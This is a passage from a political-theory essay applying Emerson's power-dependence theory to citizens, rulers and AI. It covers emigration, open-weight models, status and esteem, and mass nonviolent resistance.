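Withdrawal works by reducing what citizens want from a ruler, so finding substitutes for them does not directly weaken it. The ruler may even lose a reason to forbid it. Valley kings pursued hill peoples partly for their labour, but a ruler with enough machines might not care who was lying flat. People who withdrew would gain some independence from him but no influence over him, as the figures for the two kinds of balance showed.

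Rulers can still make withdrawal illegal or very expensive. Communist Czechoslovakia prosecuted people who avoided work as "parasites", so many dissidents took jobs as stokers or night watchmen. A government that controlled most incomes would hardly need such a law, because it could make those incomes depend on an approved identity and a clean record. People with no land or savings would have to comply.

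Even people with land would be safe only while nobody powerful wanted it. Holmes warns that a government can override local objections to get land for data centres. He writes that American history is "not reassuring" about communities that hold land the powerful want and supply nothing they need. A village that grows its own food has little use for the ruler's payments, but it still depends on him not to take its fields.

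## Network extension: finding other sources for what the ruler provides

People who can't stop wanting medicine, schooling or an income may be able to get them from someone other than the ruler. In Emerson's theory, this is network extension.

### New lenders

Emerson illustrates network extension with borrowers as well as children. Many home builders need capital and only one agent lends it, so he can set harsh terms. When a second lender opens, the agent's power over the builders shrinks, although they want to borrow as much as before and have made no agreement among themselves.

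The builders could also lend to each other from a common fund, as members of a credit union do. That would close the network, as when B and C become friends. If they agreed instead that none of them would borrow at more than 5%, they would form a coalition but still have only one lender.

Network extension spreads dependence over more sources but does not end it. Emerson's example is the Hopi, a Native American people whose children depended on many "mothers" in the extended family and therefore less on any one of them. The new relation may also be unequal. A builder who finds a second lender may still need each lender more than either needs the builder, because each may lend to a thousand builders.

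### Leaving for another state

Another state can provide almost everything a ruler provides, including protection, but usually only to people who move there. *Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman, 1978) describes societies in which people left so easily that no state formed. Among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, families who found a chief too demanding joined another band.

Easy exit can also have the opposite result. Hirschman cites the argument that plentiful free land favours slavery, because lords who need workers have no gentler way to keep them from leaving.

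Ireland and East Germany were both losing people in the 1950s, and both governments regarded the departures as a threat to the country's existence. In the second half of the decade, Ireland lost about 15 of every 1,000 residents a year, mostly to Britain, and in 1958 its parties accepted a plan to develop the economy and give people a reason to stay. East Germany instead built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop people from leaving.

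European governments in the nineteenth century had worried much less about emigration. They had more people than jobs, and Hirschman observes that the ships to America carried many "actual or potential anarchists and socialists". He cites a study of Italy before the First World War in which higher emigration went with fewer socialist votes. He also suggests that emigration may have made it safer for governments to extend the vote to those who stayed.

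### East Germany in 1989

The Berlin Wall held for 28 years. Then in May 1989 Hungary, a communist state where East Germans often took holidays, began to remove its fence along the Austrian border. On 11 September it let East Germans cross freely, and tens of thousands reached West Germany within weeks. West Germany treated them as its own citizens, so they could settle there.

Protests grew among the people left behind, though the emigration should have calmed them if it worked only as a safety valve. In Leipzig some demonstrators shouted that they wanted to leave and others that they were staying. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched there while the security forces stood aside. The party leader, Erich Honecker, resigned nine days later, and the Wall opened on 9 November.

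Hirschman returned to the case in a 1993 essay and concluded that exit and voice had reinforced each other, because seeing so many people leave drove others to speak up. Pfaff and Kim (2003), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics in Collective Action*, compared East German counties and found that departures went with more protest only up to a point. Beyond that, further departures went with less protest, probably because too many potential organisers had left. Emigration helped cause the collapse, but so did the East German leaders' knowledge that they could no longer count on Soviet troops.

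Research on other countries has found that emigration can either weaken or help sustain autocracies. *Restraining the Huddled Masses* (Miller and Peters 2020) used half a century of migration data to estimate how many people would leave each autocracy, and for which countries, given its geography and economy. Autocracies whose people were likely to go to democracies were more likely to become democratic. But regimes were more likely to survive when more people were expected to leave for economic reasons, and these regimes can benefit from the money that emigrants send home.

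In *Exit, Voice, and Political Change* (2019), Karadja and Prawitz studied Swedish emigration to the United States, which rose sharply after severe frosts in the 1860s. Because the frosts hit some places harder than others, they could separate the effects of emigration from other differences between places. Where more people had left, more of those who remained later joined the labour movement and went on strike, and local governments spent more on welfare. This was probably partly because workers who could leave for America risked less by organising, and employers had to treat them better to keep them.

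The Swedish result would probably not hold in a country where AI did most of the work, because employers there would have little reason to keep anybody. The effect of emigration to democracies might last longer, if it comes from what emigrants learn abroad and pass on to people at home.

### Rulers who don't mind, and countries that won't admit

A ruler who could get revenue and labor from AI would have much less reason to stop people from leaving. He might be glad to see discontented people go, since each of them is a possible rebel and costs money to support. Cuba did something like this in 1980, when it let about 125,000 people leave from the port of Mariel. Hirschman notes that many authoritarian regimes go further and deport their opponents.

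Such a ruler might still stop the few engineers he needed from leaving, along with people who could campaign against him from abroad. Everyone else could leave, but threatening to do so would win them nothing, as in the game of exit, voice and loyalty.

Emigrants also need a country that will let them in. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country but no general right to settle in another. In 1778 the French statesman Turgot hoped that America's welcome to the oppressed would force European governments to become "just and enlightened". America needed settlers and workers at the time. If AI did most of the work in rich countries too, their governments would lose one of their main reasons to admit foreigners but would still have to house and support those they admitted.

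Some people would still be welcome, such as those with money, rare skills or close relatives abroad. The Refugee Convention forbids states from sending refugees back to persecution, but it does not require them to admit people whose own government merely neglects them. West Germany took in East Germans largely because it considered them part of the same nation. Ties like that might outlast the demand for workers, but most people have no second country that regards them as its own.

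Money crosses borders more easily than people do. Montesquieu thought that merchants' ability to send their wealth abroad made eighteenth-century kings govern more wisely. Hirschman agrees that capital flight can restrain a ruler, but adds that rich people also use the threat of it to block taxes and social reforms. AI would probably make this inequality worse, because the owners of machines would have wealth to move and people who lived on a state payment would not.

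### Cities, firms and mutual aid

Most people would rather not emigrate, and they can get some services from other providers at home. In many countries, cities and regions run schools, clinics and police forces, and people who dislike one city can move to another without a visa. But Hirschman points out that in the United States wealth and race determined who could move, with "appalling consequences" for the big cities that the better-off left behind. Local governments also usually depend on the national government for much of their money and for their legal powers.

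Firms sell schooling, health care and security to those who can pay. Some also provide these services to their employees, who then depend less on the state and more on their employer. An employer who could replace those employees with AI would have little reason to keep providing these services.

Citizens can pool their own money instead. Before Britain introduced national insurance in 1911, millions of workers belonged to friendly societies, which collected small regular contributions and paid members who fell ill. Such a fund works because only a few members are ill at once. If AI took away most of the members' wages, nearly all of them would need help at once and few could contribute. Mutual aid therefore protects people better against a ruler who neglects them than against a general loss of income.

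Providers inside the country also need the ruler to tolerate them. In 2013 Egypt's government froze the funds of more than a thousand charities that it linked to the Muslim Brotherhood, the Islamist movement of the Egyptian president the army had just overthrown. Many poor Egyptians had relied on clinics run by such charities.

### AI that people run themselves

Much of what people get from teachers, doctors, lawyers and officials is knowledge, and AI can now provide a good deal of it. But someone who uses a company's chatbot depends on the company, which can raise its prices, record their questions or close their account. Open-weight models reduce this dependence because their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run the model privately.

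Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model fits on the phone. In *Local Inference with LLMs* (Mattheij, 2026), the owner of a small firm explains that it proofreads reports on its own machines because the reports contain other companies' secrets, and sending them to an AI provider would break the firm's confidentiality agreements. A journalist or dissident who wants to keep documents from the state has the same reason to run a model privately.

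Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two of the larger open models, China's GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

By December 2026 the best open models were a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them on an index of AI ability. The top open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the top public closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had reached 337 about 93 days before Kimi did. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI, a research organisation, had put the average gap at four months. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, at six to seven months according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. These figures leave out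 the stronger models that companies have not released.

A delay of a few months hardly matters for many purposes. A model that gives sound advice about a tenancy dispute is just as useful after a better one appears. The delay matters more when people are competing with someone who has the newer model, such as when they try to keep a government out of their phones or sell work that a large firm can also offer.

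### Chips and power

Running a large model can cost millions, even when downloading it costs little. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion weights, and its developer recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. In *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, the Chinese technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026) puts the cost of the hardware at more than 17 million yuan, or well over $2 million. At full load the chips would draw nearly 45 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary home's supply can carry.

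Smaller models run on less hardware. *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that GLM-5.2 runs on eight chips in a machine that costs 1.88 million yuan. Most households couldn't afford that machine, but a town, a university or a large cooperative could.

People with less money have to accept a weaker model. On the index that Mozilla uses, the best model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 below. This gap narrows over time. A 2025 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

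People can also rent access to an open model. Many companies can run the same model and compete for customers, which puts those customers in the position of Emerson's builders after new lenders arrive. But these companies buy their chips from a few manufacturers, need electricity and a working network, and rely on a few developers to keep publishing models. A downloaded model keeps working if its developer stops publishing, but it gradually falls behind newer ones.

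### The case for spreading AI widely

Drago and Laine want to spread AI partly to keep people economically useful. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they argue that developers should build tools that make people more productive instead of agents that replace them. A small manufacturer could adapt an open model to its own machines and customers, and keep its data away from the big AI companies. Later, each person might have an agent that closely followed their judgement. The state would tax the agent's earnings as that person's income.

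This could reduce a ruler's power advantage in two ways. People would need the ruler less because they could earn a living, and the ruler would need them more because he would want to tax their earnings. Ordinary network extension only reduces people's need for the ruler.

But rulers and large firms can use open models too. A model that lets a shopkeeper manage without an accountant also lets a ministry employ fewer clerks. If the shopkeeper's judgement eventually added nothing to the model's work, the state could tax the model's owner and ignore the shopkeeper. Drago and Laine accept that making people more productive won't work forever. They hope it will last long enough for more people to gain a share in the AI economy and for democracies to grow stronger.

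The main objection is that spreading powerful AI also arms attackers. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. No company can cut off an attacker who runs an open model privately, and a skilled user can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

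Drago and Laine take this risk seriously, but they would rather limit the damage attackers can do than limit who has AI. Their proposals include rewriting old software, checking orders for synthetic DNA and monitoring sewage for new diseases. They think putting AI under the control of a few organisations is the most likely way to create rulers who need nobody, and that the public might accept such control after a disaster.

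Their answer is more convincing for software than for disease. Firefox's developers can deliver updates sooner, and the gap of six or seven months gives defenders with better closed models time to find flaws first. Nobody can correct a virus once it is spreading, and vaccines take time to make and distribute. There is a good case for spreading models that help people farm, study or run a business, and for withholding any that would substantially help someone make a biological weapon until better defences exist. But the same general model may be able to do both.

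### Permission

Governments can also limit open models. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that developers have already made public and promises simpler licensing for other open-source exports. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, and mentioned AI systems that can write and modify malicious software.

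Chinese developers could still publish models under these rules. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account linked to state television said six days later that two of them, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed the registration for open releases.

The exemption may reflect what a government can enforce, since it can stop the next release but cannot recall files that people around the world have already copied. This matters to people far from China. In August 2026, seven of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were Chinese open models. American open models such as Ergo are another source. Mozilla reports that Washington also debated a ban in the summer of 2026 but decided against it.

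These debates were largely about rival states and misuse, but a ruler could use similar tools to control his own citizens. He could require a licence for large purchases of chips, or inspect the few buildings with enough power to run a big model. Small models that run on phones would be much harder to suppress.

### What people cannot get elsewhere

Citizens have the best alternatives for advice, teaching and translation, because a modest computer can now provide a useful version of each. They also have alternatives for routine schooling and health care where cities, firms or charities have the money and permission to provide them. Income is harder to replace, because an open model helps people earn a living only while somebody will pay for what they do with it.

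Citizens have hardly any other source of legal standing within their country. AI can draft a contract or explain an eviction notice, but it can't make a court enforce the contract or the police respect a tenant's rights. A foreign passport mainly helps people who can use it to leave.

Physical safety has the fewest alternative sources. Private guards may stop a burglar, but they work under the ruler's laws and can't lawfully keep his police out. An armed group strong enough to do that would be fighting the ruler for the territory, and the people it protected would depend on the group. The only other protector is usually another state, and to reach it people have to cross the border and be let in.

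This limits what network extension can do, even if it works very well for everything else. Suppose the citizens' investment of 10 is split equally between services and safety. They could get 30% of the services elsewhere but only 10% of the safety, so by the earlier formula their dependence is 3.5 + 4.5 = 8. If new sources let them get 90% of the services elsewhere, their dependence would fall to 0.5 + 4.5 = 5. A ruler whose dependence on them had fallen to 2 would still have an advantage of 3.

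## Status-giving: making the ruler want what citizens can grant

Status-giving makes the ruler need citizens more, because he comes to want the recognition they give him. It differs from finding other sources of medicine or income, which reduces citizens' need for the ruler.

### The members who could leave

Emerson explains this operation with the same imaginary group of five that he uses for withdrawal. He assumes that the more the group values a member, the more it depends on that member, that other groups value the same people, and that all five members initially want what the group offers equally. The most valued members therefore depend least on the group, since they could easily join another. Emerson calls this precarious because the members most likely to leave are the ones the group needs most.

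Giving status to the two most valued members changes the figures as follows:

| Member | Group's dependence on member | Member's dependence, before | Group's advantage, before | Member's dependence, after | Group's advantage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most valued | 5 | 1 | −4 | 5 | 0 |
| Second | 4 | 2 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| Third | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Fourth | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Least valued | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

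The group's power advantage over its most valued member is the member's dependence on the group minus the group's dependence on the member. It starts at 1 − 5 = −4 and rises to 5 − 5 = 0 once the member wants the status that only this group gives.

Status-giving raises the group's power over its most valued member from 1 to 5 and leaves that member's power over the group at 5. A ruler whom citizens had honoured in this way could still demand as much of them as before, but they could demand more of him. Honours also risk entrenching him. Magee and Galinsky (2008), in *Social hierarchy*, treat status and power as separate bases of rank and argue that both tend to reinforce themselves.

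Status can include higher pay, but prestige costs a group less. If the group pays its best member more, it has less money for everyone else, but it can give him the seat of honour every week without running out of prestige.

Prestige is easy to give, but it stays scarce and valuable because people judge each other by comparison, and not everyone can be above average. The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit make this point in *The Hidden Economy of Esteem* (2000). A householder who clears litter from the pavement wins admiration if few others bother, but hardly any if everyone does it.

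Emerson also reports some experimental support. Highly valued members conformed strongly to their group only if other groups valued them too. He takes this as a sign that groups use special rewards to keep people who could leave, and that these rewards give the group power over them. He gives the result in one sentence, without figures, so it is only weak evidence.

### Why a machine's praise might not do

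Emerson later studied rulers in *Charismatic Kingship* (1983), which examines how a state and its authority formed in Baltistan, a mountain region in what is now northern Pakistan. His earlier table suggests how a ruler with AI would fit. Such a ruler resembles the most valued member, except that he doesn't have to leave, only to be able to do without the others.

Esteem is the most promising thing citizens can offer a ruler, because it seems to be worth having only from people who are free to refuse it. The idea appears in Xenophon's *Hiero*, a Greek dialogue from the fourth century BC, in which the poet Simonides tells the tyrant Hiero that he surely enjoys being honoured above all other men. Hiero replies that services from frightened people "are not honours". He says that people who have to rise from their seats when he enters don't do it to honour him, and that many bring presents to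 a man they hate just when they expect him to harm them. Real honour, he says, comes from people who regard someone as their benefactor and make way for him unprompted.

Brennan and Pettit explain that fear cannot produce real esteem because esteem is a favourable judgement, and people cannot form a judgement at will. They can decide whether to look at what a ruler has done, but not what they think of it once they have looked. A threat or a bribe can therefore change what they say about him without changing their opinion of him.

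Forcing citizens to praise a ruler also makes their praise less informative. Suppose that half of the citizens admire him. If everyone praises him out of fear, he learns nothing from one citizen's praise, and the chance that the citizen admires him is still 50%. Now suppose that people can safely keep quiet, and that all the admirers praise him but only a quarter of the others do. The chance that someone who praises him admires him is then 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.125), or 80%. A ruler who wants to know that people admire him therefore has to let them withhold praise.

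AI does not obviously give him a way round this. A ruler could order thousands of admiring letters from a language model, but he would know that no admirers had written them. Praise from a model trained to praise him would be like a paid flatterer's, because he would get it whatever he did. He might come to care about the assessments of a model that was free to criticise him, as a chess player cares about an engine's assessment of a game. That would be a real substitute for citizens' approval, though it would also expose him to criticism he might not want to hear.

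The ruler could perhaps use surveillance software to learn what people write in private while still forcing them to cheer in public. But people who knew about the software would start to flatter him in private messages too, and if he learned that they despised him, he still would not have their esteem.

### Praise that nobody means

Rulers may be content with praise they know is false. Hafiz al-Asad, who ruled Syria from 1970 to 2000, had newspapers and television call him the nation's father and a "gallant knight". The Australian magazine Inside Story quotes the political scientist Xavier Márquez on the claim that Asad was also the country's premier pharmacist, and asks who could have believed it.

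According to the political scientist Lisa Wedeen in *Ambiguities after Asad* (2000), Syrians acted "as if" they revered Asad, and the regime spent scarce money on this performance to secure obedience rather than belief. Anybody who saw neighbours holding up placards that formed the leader's face could feel alone in not believing. The more absurd the performance, the more clearly it showed that the regime could make people obey. Wedeen observes that imprisonment and torture declined in the 1990s, when the cult partly replaced them as a means of securing obedience.

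She recounts one such performance in *Acting “As If”* (1998). A visiting officer ordered soldiers to describe their dreams of the night before. One said he had seen the leader's image in the sky and climbed ladders of fire to kiss it, and another had seen him crush the sun and light the earth with his own face. A third said he had dreamt that his mother was a prostitute in the officer's bedroom, and the army beat and discharged him. He later explained that he had been thinking of his country.

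In Emerson's terms, the ruler extracts this kind of praise with the power he already has. It gives citizens no power over him, because they cannot safely withhold it. Many Syrians told jokes about Asad, which let them discover that others didn't believe the praise either. But they still joined in the ceremonies, and Wedeen argues that the regime needed nothing more from them.

A machine could not easily supply this either, because a fake crowd would not prove that real people obeyed. But a ruler with good enough surveillance and automated police might no longer need that proof.

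Forced praise does have a practical drawback for rulers. If praising the leader is well rewarded, opportunists do it as warmly as true admirers. Ordinary compliments soon stop being evidence of loyalty, so people have to say something more extravagant. Victoria University of Wellington's *Cult of personality*, a page about Márquez's research, calls this overblown praise "flattery inflation". A ruler surrounded by it cannot tell who would defend him. When rebels advanced across Syria to Damascus in under two weeks in late 2024, much of the army under Bashshar, Asad's son and successor, did not fight.

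Even rulers who cared nothing for admiration have had a reason to want sincere support, because soldiers who believe in a ruler are more likely to fight for him and willing taxpayers are cheaper to collect from. AI that could do the soldiers' work and replace the taxes would remove this reason, leaving only the wish to be admired for its own sake. The claim that AI cannot replace esteem is true only of that wish, which is just part of why rulers have sought esteem.

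Even that wish might not require real admirers if the ruler did not know the difference. Brennan and Pettit note that the mere appearance of esteem can give someone a flattering image of himself. An aide could keep a vain ruler happy by passing off machine-written letters as the people's own. The ruler would then think citizens were meeting his need, but they would get nothing in return.

### Choosing whose opinion counts

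A ruler who wants real esteem may not want it from citizens. Emerson's own assumptions raise this difficulty. If other groups also value a group's most valued member, they can honour him too, so his own group gains power over him only if he prefers its honours.

Brennan and Pettit describe how academics who do badly by the usual measures argue for other measures, or compare themselves only with people in their own speciality. A ruler has far more freedom to do this. He can care about the opinions of his generals, foreign heads of state or the people who build his AI systems, and regard the public as unfit to judge him. In the earlier example, recognition that only citizens could give raised the ruler's dependence on them from 2 to 8. If elites could supply two-thirds of that recognition, his dependence would rise only to 4.

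Citizens might still have some influence over the ruler through the elites. Brennan and Pettit point out that people share in the reputation of those they associate with. A foreign leader who answers to voters may not want to appear beside a ruler whose own people despise him. But this only affects rulers who want invitations from democracies.

### Wanting obedience more than respect

The hardest objection to answer is that some rulers don't much care what anybody thinks. According to Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self*, power affects people psychologically largely because it frees them from depending on others and lets them ignore others' concerns. If that holds for rulers, one who gained AI might stop caring what citizens think at about the same time as he stopped needing their work.

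The tyrant in Xenophon's *Hiero* wants his subjects' esteem, but they benefit little from it. Hiero says he lives like a man whom everyone has condemned to death, and Simonides asks why he doesn't give up power. Hiero answers that no tyrant could ever repay all the people he had robbed. He wants honour but wants safety more. His answer also suggests that the prospect of esteem has the least influence on the rulers who have behaved worst, because they can no longer earn it. *Hiero* is fiction by someone who never ruled a city, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't prove that real tyrants feel this way.

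Some cases point the other way. Brennan and Pettit suggest that Oskar Schindler, the German factory owner who saved his Jewish workers from the Nazi death camps, may have done so because he found it hard to live with their low opinion of him. The workers had almost no other power over him. But this is a guess about his motives, and most employers of forced labour did not save their workers. Schindler also saw his workers up close, whereas a ruler can avoid meeting the people who think badly of him.

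### Rewarding service and flattering power

Even a ruler who craves citizens' esteem has no reason to treat them well unless their esteem depends on how he treats them. Suppose their esteem is worth 6 to him. He would lose that 6 by closing the schools if people would then stop admiring him, but he would lose nothing if they would applaud him either way. Recognition therefore gives citizens power over him only when it rewards something he does for them. Flattery doesn't give them this power, because it makes him feel just as honoured without his having to do anything for them.

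One advantage citizens have in rewarding service is that forming an opinion takes no money or meetings. People who have never met can all think worse of a ruler on the same day. Brennan and Pettit use this to explain how a rule against littering can survive even though nobody is paid to enforce it. Neighbours who see the litter think less of the person who dropped it, and he knows they do.

But people cannot choose their opinions, so they cannot threaten to withdraw their esteem as they might threaten to stop work. They can control only the attention, favourable testimony and association that Brennan and Pettit call "esteem-services". A scientist can refuse a medal, a newspaper can leave out the ruler's speech, and citizens can stay away from a rally. These services also lose their value if people sell them openly. If a novelist praises a minister in exchange for a grant, neither the public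 nor the minister will find the praise convincing.

Rulers can also earn esteem without doing much for it. Simonides tells Hiero that a friendly greeting or an invitation pleases people more when it comes from a ruler than from a private citizen. People also judge by comparison, so a merely idle ruler may look admirable after a brutal one.

More seriously, people can judge a ruler only by what they know of him. If he controls the news, they may sincerely admire him for schools he never built. AI could make such deception much easier by tailoring a false story to each listener. The ruler would then have real esteem from real people who were free to refuse it, but he would not have to serve them to get it.

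### A hold or only a hope

Status-giving could in principle give citizens power over a ruler who needed nothing else from them. It would work if the ruler wanted to be admired for his own conduct, cared what ordinary people thought, and could neither silence them nor deceive them about what he had done.

Citizens can do something about the last two conditions, for example by protecting newspapers and keeping independent records of what the government does. They can do very little about the first two, which depend on the ruler's character. Citizens can therefore hope that status-giving will restrain a ruler who could replace them, but in most cases they can't rely on it. They have more power where a ruler can lose office because they think badly of him, as in an election, but that power comes from his dependence on their votes, whether or not he cares to be admired.

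Citizens also cannot count on the next ruler to want the same recognition. Hafiz al-Asad's picture was everywhere in Syria for much of his rule. Wedeen writes that within months of Hafiz's death, his son Bashar had reportedly ordered his own picture removed from all non-governmental buildings.

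## Coalition formation: citizens who refuse together

A ruler needs clerical work, but he hardly needs any particular clerk. If one clerk refuses an order, the ruler can give it to another, so his best alternative to any one citizen is usually another citizen.

Coalition formation takes that alternative away because the citizens deal with the ruler as one party, which Emerson calls a "collective actor". His historical example is organised labour. An employer who can choose among separate workers can hold wages down to whatever the most desperate will accept, but not if they all bargain through a union.

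Emerson adds the condition that the members must be able to enjoy jointly what the stronger party provides. Workers can all benefit from a higher wage rate or a safer factory, but only one of them can become foreman, so an employer might split the union by offering its leader that job. Rulers can likewise split a coalition of citizens by offering its leaders government posts.

### How many have to refuse

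The number of people who must join depends on how much of their work the ruler can get done elsewhere. Suppose a tax office's clerks can all do each other's work, the ruler values that work at 10, and outsiders could do 20% of it. If 60% of the clerks refuse, the other 40% and the outsiders can still do 60% of the work. By the formula used earlier, the ruler's dependence on the strikers is then 10 × 0.4 = 4. If all the clerks refuse, it is 8. If fewer than 20% refuse, it is zero, because outsiders can replace them.

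If AI raises the outside share to 80%, a strike by all the clerks gives them a power of only 2. A strike by 60% of them gives the strikers none, since AI and the remaining clerks can do all the work. The strikers have no power until more than 80% of the clerks join.

AI therefore weakens the coalition by reducing what a complete strike could win and by raising the number of people who must join before a strike can win anything. Real clerks are not fully interchangeable, however, so a few who understood an old computer system might stop the whole office.

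### Coalitions in the laboratory

Emerson reports that in his early experiments, weak participants formed coalitions to control strong ones. He also found that a coalition's least dependent member received the largest rewards. If this holds for citizens, a coalition may have to offer the most to people who could manage without it, such as skilled workers whom AI has not yet replaced.

Weak participants can gain power by bargaining as a single unit, but the designs of many later experiments ruled this out, according to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding. In the network of three described earlier, B and C instead bid against each other until they kept almost nothing.

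Karen Cook and Mary Gillmore let participants form coalitions in *Power, Dependence, and Coalitions* (1984). They found that unequal power led the weaker participants to combine. Coalitions of all the weaker participants balanced the network and tended to last. Coalitions that left somebody out tended to break down, and they did not balance the network because the strong participant could still deal with the outsider.

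The 24-point game shows why such coalitions are fragile. Suppose B and C both promise never to accept less than 12 points. A must then give 12 to one of them each round, so they average 6 each, far more than they would get by bidding against each other. But the one A is about to leave out could break the promise, offer A 13 and keep 11 instead of getting nothing.

Citizens who might refuse a ruler are similarly tempted to let others take the risk, because everyone benefits if he gives way but only those who refuse him risk their jobs or their freedom. If everyone reasons this way, nobody refuses.

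Groups can partly overcome this by putting pressure on their own members. Emerson describes a group's norms as demands that all the members make together on any one of them. For example, a worker who crosses a picket line to keep his wages may lose his friends.

### Gene Sharp's theory of obedience

In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), the American political scientist Gene Sharp argued that rulers get all their power from other people's labour, skills and property, from a widespread belief that they have the right to rule, and from the police and soldiers who punish disobedience. All of these depend on people doing as they are told, so a ruler loses power if enough people refuse.

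This is close to Emerson's equation of power with dependence. Sharp applies it to force as well, because a ruler who sends soldiers against strikers depends on the soldiers' obedience. Both claims need qualification if machines can do the work and the punishing. The theory describes rulers who have only people to rely on, as every ruler did when Sharp was writing.

### How often mass refusal has worked

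In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Stephan and Chenoweth compared major violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns, which used methods such as strikes, boycotts and demonstrations, succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for the violent ones.

Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 2019. It covers campaigns that tried to remove a country's leaders or win independence for a territory. A campaign counts as a success if it achieved this within a year of its peak. Of the 565 campaigns that had ended, the outcomes were:

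| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

People may take up arms where peaceful protest looks hopeless, which could make nonviolence look more effective than it is. Chenoweth replies that nonviolent campaigns still do better after allowing for the type of regime, its military capacity and how harshly it represses people. But researchers who reanalysed the data found that modest changes to the statistical model could remove much of the advantage.

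The two-to-one ratio is therefore uncertain. What matters more here is that unarmed people have brought down many governments, and how they did it.

### Soldiers and police who change sides

Chenoweth's main explanation is that nonviolent campaigns attract more people, from more parts of society. A large and varied movement is more likely to include people the government relies on, or to win them over. In South Africa, many white business owners turned to the anti-apartheid movement after international sanctions and black South Africans' strikes and boycotts. In Sudan in 2019, labour unions and professional associations stopped cooperating with the regime.

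Soldiers and police matter most, because a government that loses them cannot force anybody else to work. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators. Stephan and Chenoweth argue that security forces are more likely to refuse when protesters are unarmed. Soldiers have less to fear from unarmed protesters and worry more about the personal and political consequences of shooting them. Joining armed rebels is much more dangerous for soldiers, since the rebels might kill them and the government might punish them as deserters.

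A regime's violence against unarmed people can also backfire by turning the public, foreign governments and its own supporters against it, but it doesn't always. The governments of Syria and Bahrain used force against nonviolent movements in 2011 and survived, though Syria's crackdown led to a long civil war.

Bahrain had recruited many of its police abroad, and Saudi troops arrived to support the government. Police from another country are less likely to have relatives in the crowd. In Emerson's terms, they are a substitute for citizens, and rulers had this substitute long before AI. Automated police would have no relatives at all, and they would refuse an order only if their makers or operators had set them up to.

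### Why campaigns now fail more often

Nonviolent campaigns had begun to succeed less often before police made wide use of AI. According to Chenoweth, 65% succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34% did between 2010 and 2019. Only 8% of violent campaigns succeeded in that decade. Chenoweth and Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (2022), date the start of the nonviolent decline to 2001.

According to Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, governments have defeated about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010. This figure and the 34% success rate cover different sets of movements, so they don't show that success has dropped from 34% to 10%.

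Governments may have learned to handle protest better, for example by infiltrating movements and provoking them into violence. Chenoweth thinks that changes in the movements themselves explain more:

- They have become smaller. The average campaign involved 2.7% of the population at its peak in the 1990s, but only 1.3% after 2010.
- They rely too much on marches and too little on strikes and other kinds of refusal.
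- They organise through social media, which can gather a crowd quickly but does not create an organisation able to plan and negotiate. It also makes them easier to watch.
- More than half now have a violent fringe, up from about a third, which gives governments an excuse for repression.

The reliance on marches matters most for Emerson's theory. A march shows a ruler that people are angry, but he may lose nothing if they go back to work the next day. A strike deprives him of something until he gives way. In February 2020, hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike because the government would not close the border with mainland China to keep out the coronavirus. The government then closed all but three of its border checkpoints.

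### A strike by people nobody needs

The hospital workers succeeded because Hong Kong could not do without them during an epidemic. People whose work nobody wants can organise just as well, but they have nothing of value to withhold.

In October 1936 about 200 men marched nearly 300 miles from Jarrow, in the north-east of England, to London. Their town's shipyard had closed and most of its workers were unemployed. The march was disciplined and won much public sympathy. But the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, refused to meet the marchers, and the government did little for the town. Officials also cut the men's unemployment benefit because they had been unavailable for work while marching.

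Unemployed people in Britain had done better the year before. The government introduced new benefit rates that left many families worse off, and very large crowds protested, especially in South Wales. Within weeks the government suspended the cuts. Working miners had joined the protests, and angry voters had complained to members of Parliament. The government needed the miners' work and the voters' support, even if it did not need the unemployed.

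Both groups also had the right to vote, which gave even the Jarrow marchers some power. Without the vote, people whom a ruler did not need would have little power beyond the threat of disorder, such as occupying the sites of new data centres.

### Galtung's chain

The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung pointed out this weakness in Sharp's theory in *Nonviolence in Israel/Palestine* (1989). He argued that refusing to cooperate works against a ruler who needs the people refusing, but not against one who would be content to see them gone. It also works less well when the two sides differ so much in language, religion or way of life that the ruler's supporters hardly see the protesters as people like themselves.

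Galtung's answer was a chain of intermediaries. People whom the ruler does not need try to persuade others who are socially closer to him, who then persuade others, until the pressure reaches somebody whose refusal would hurt him.

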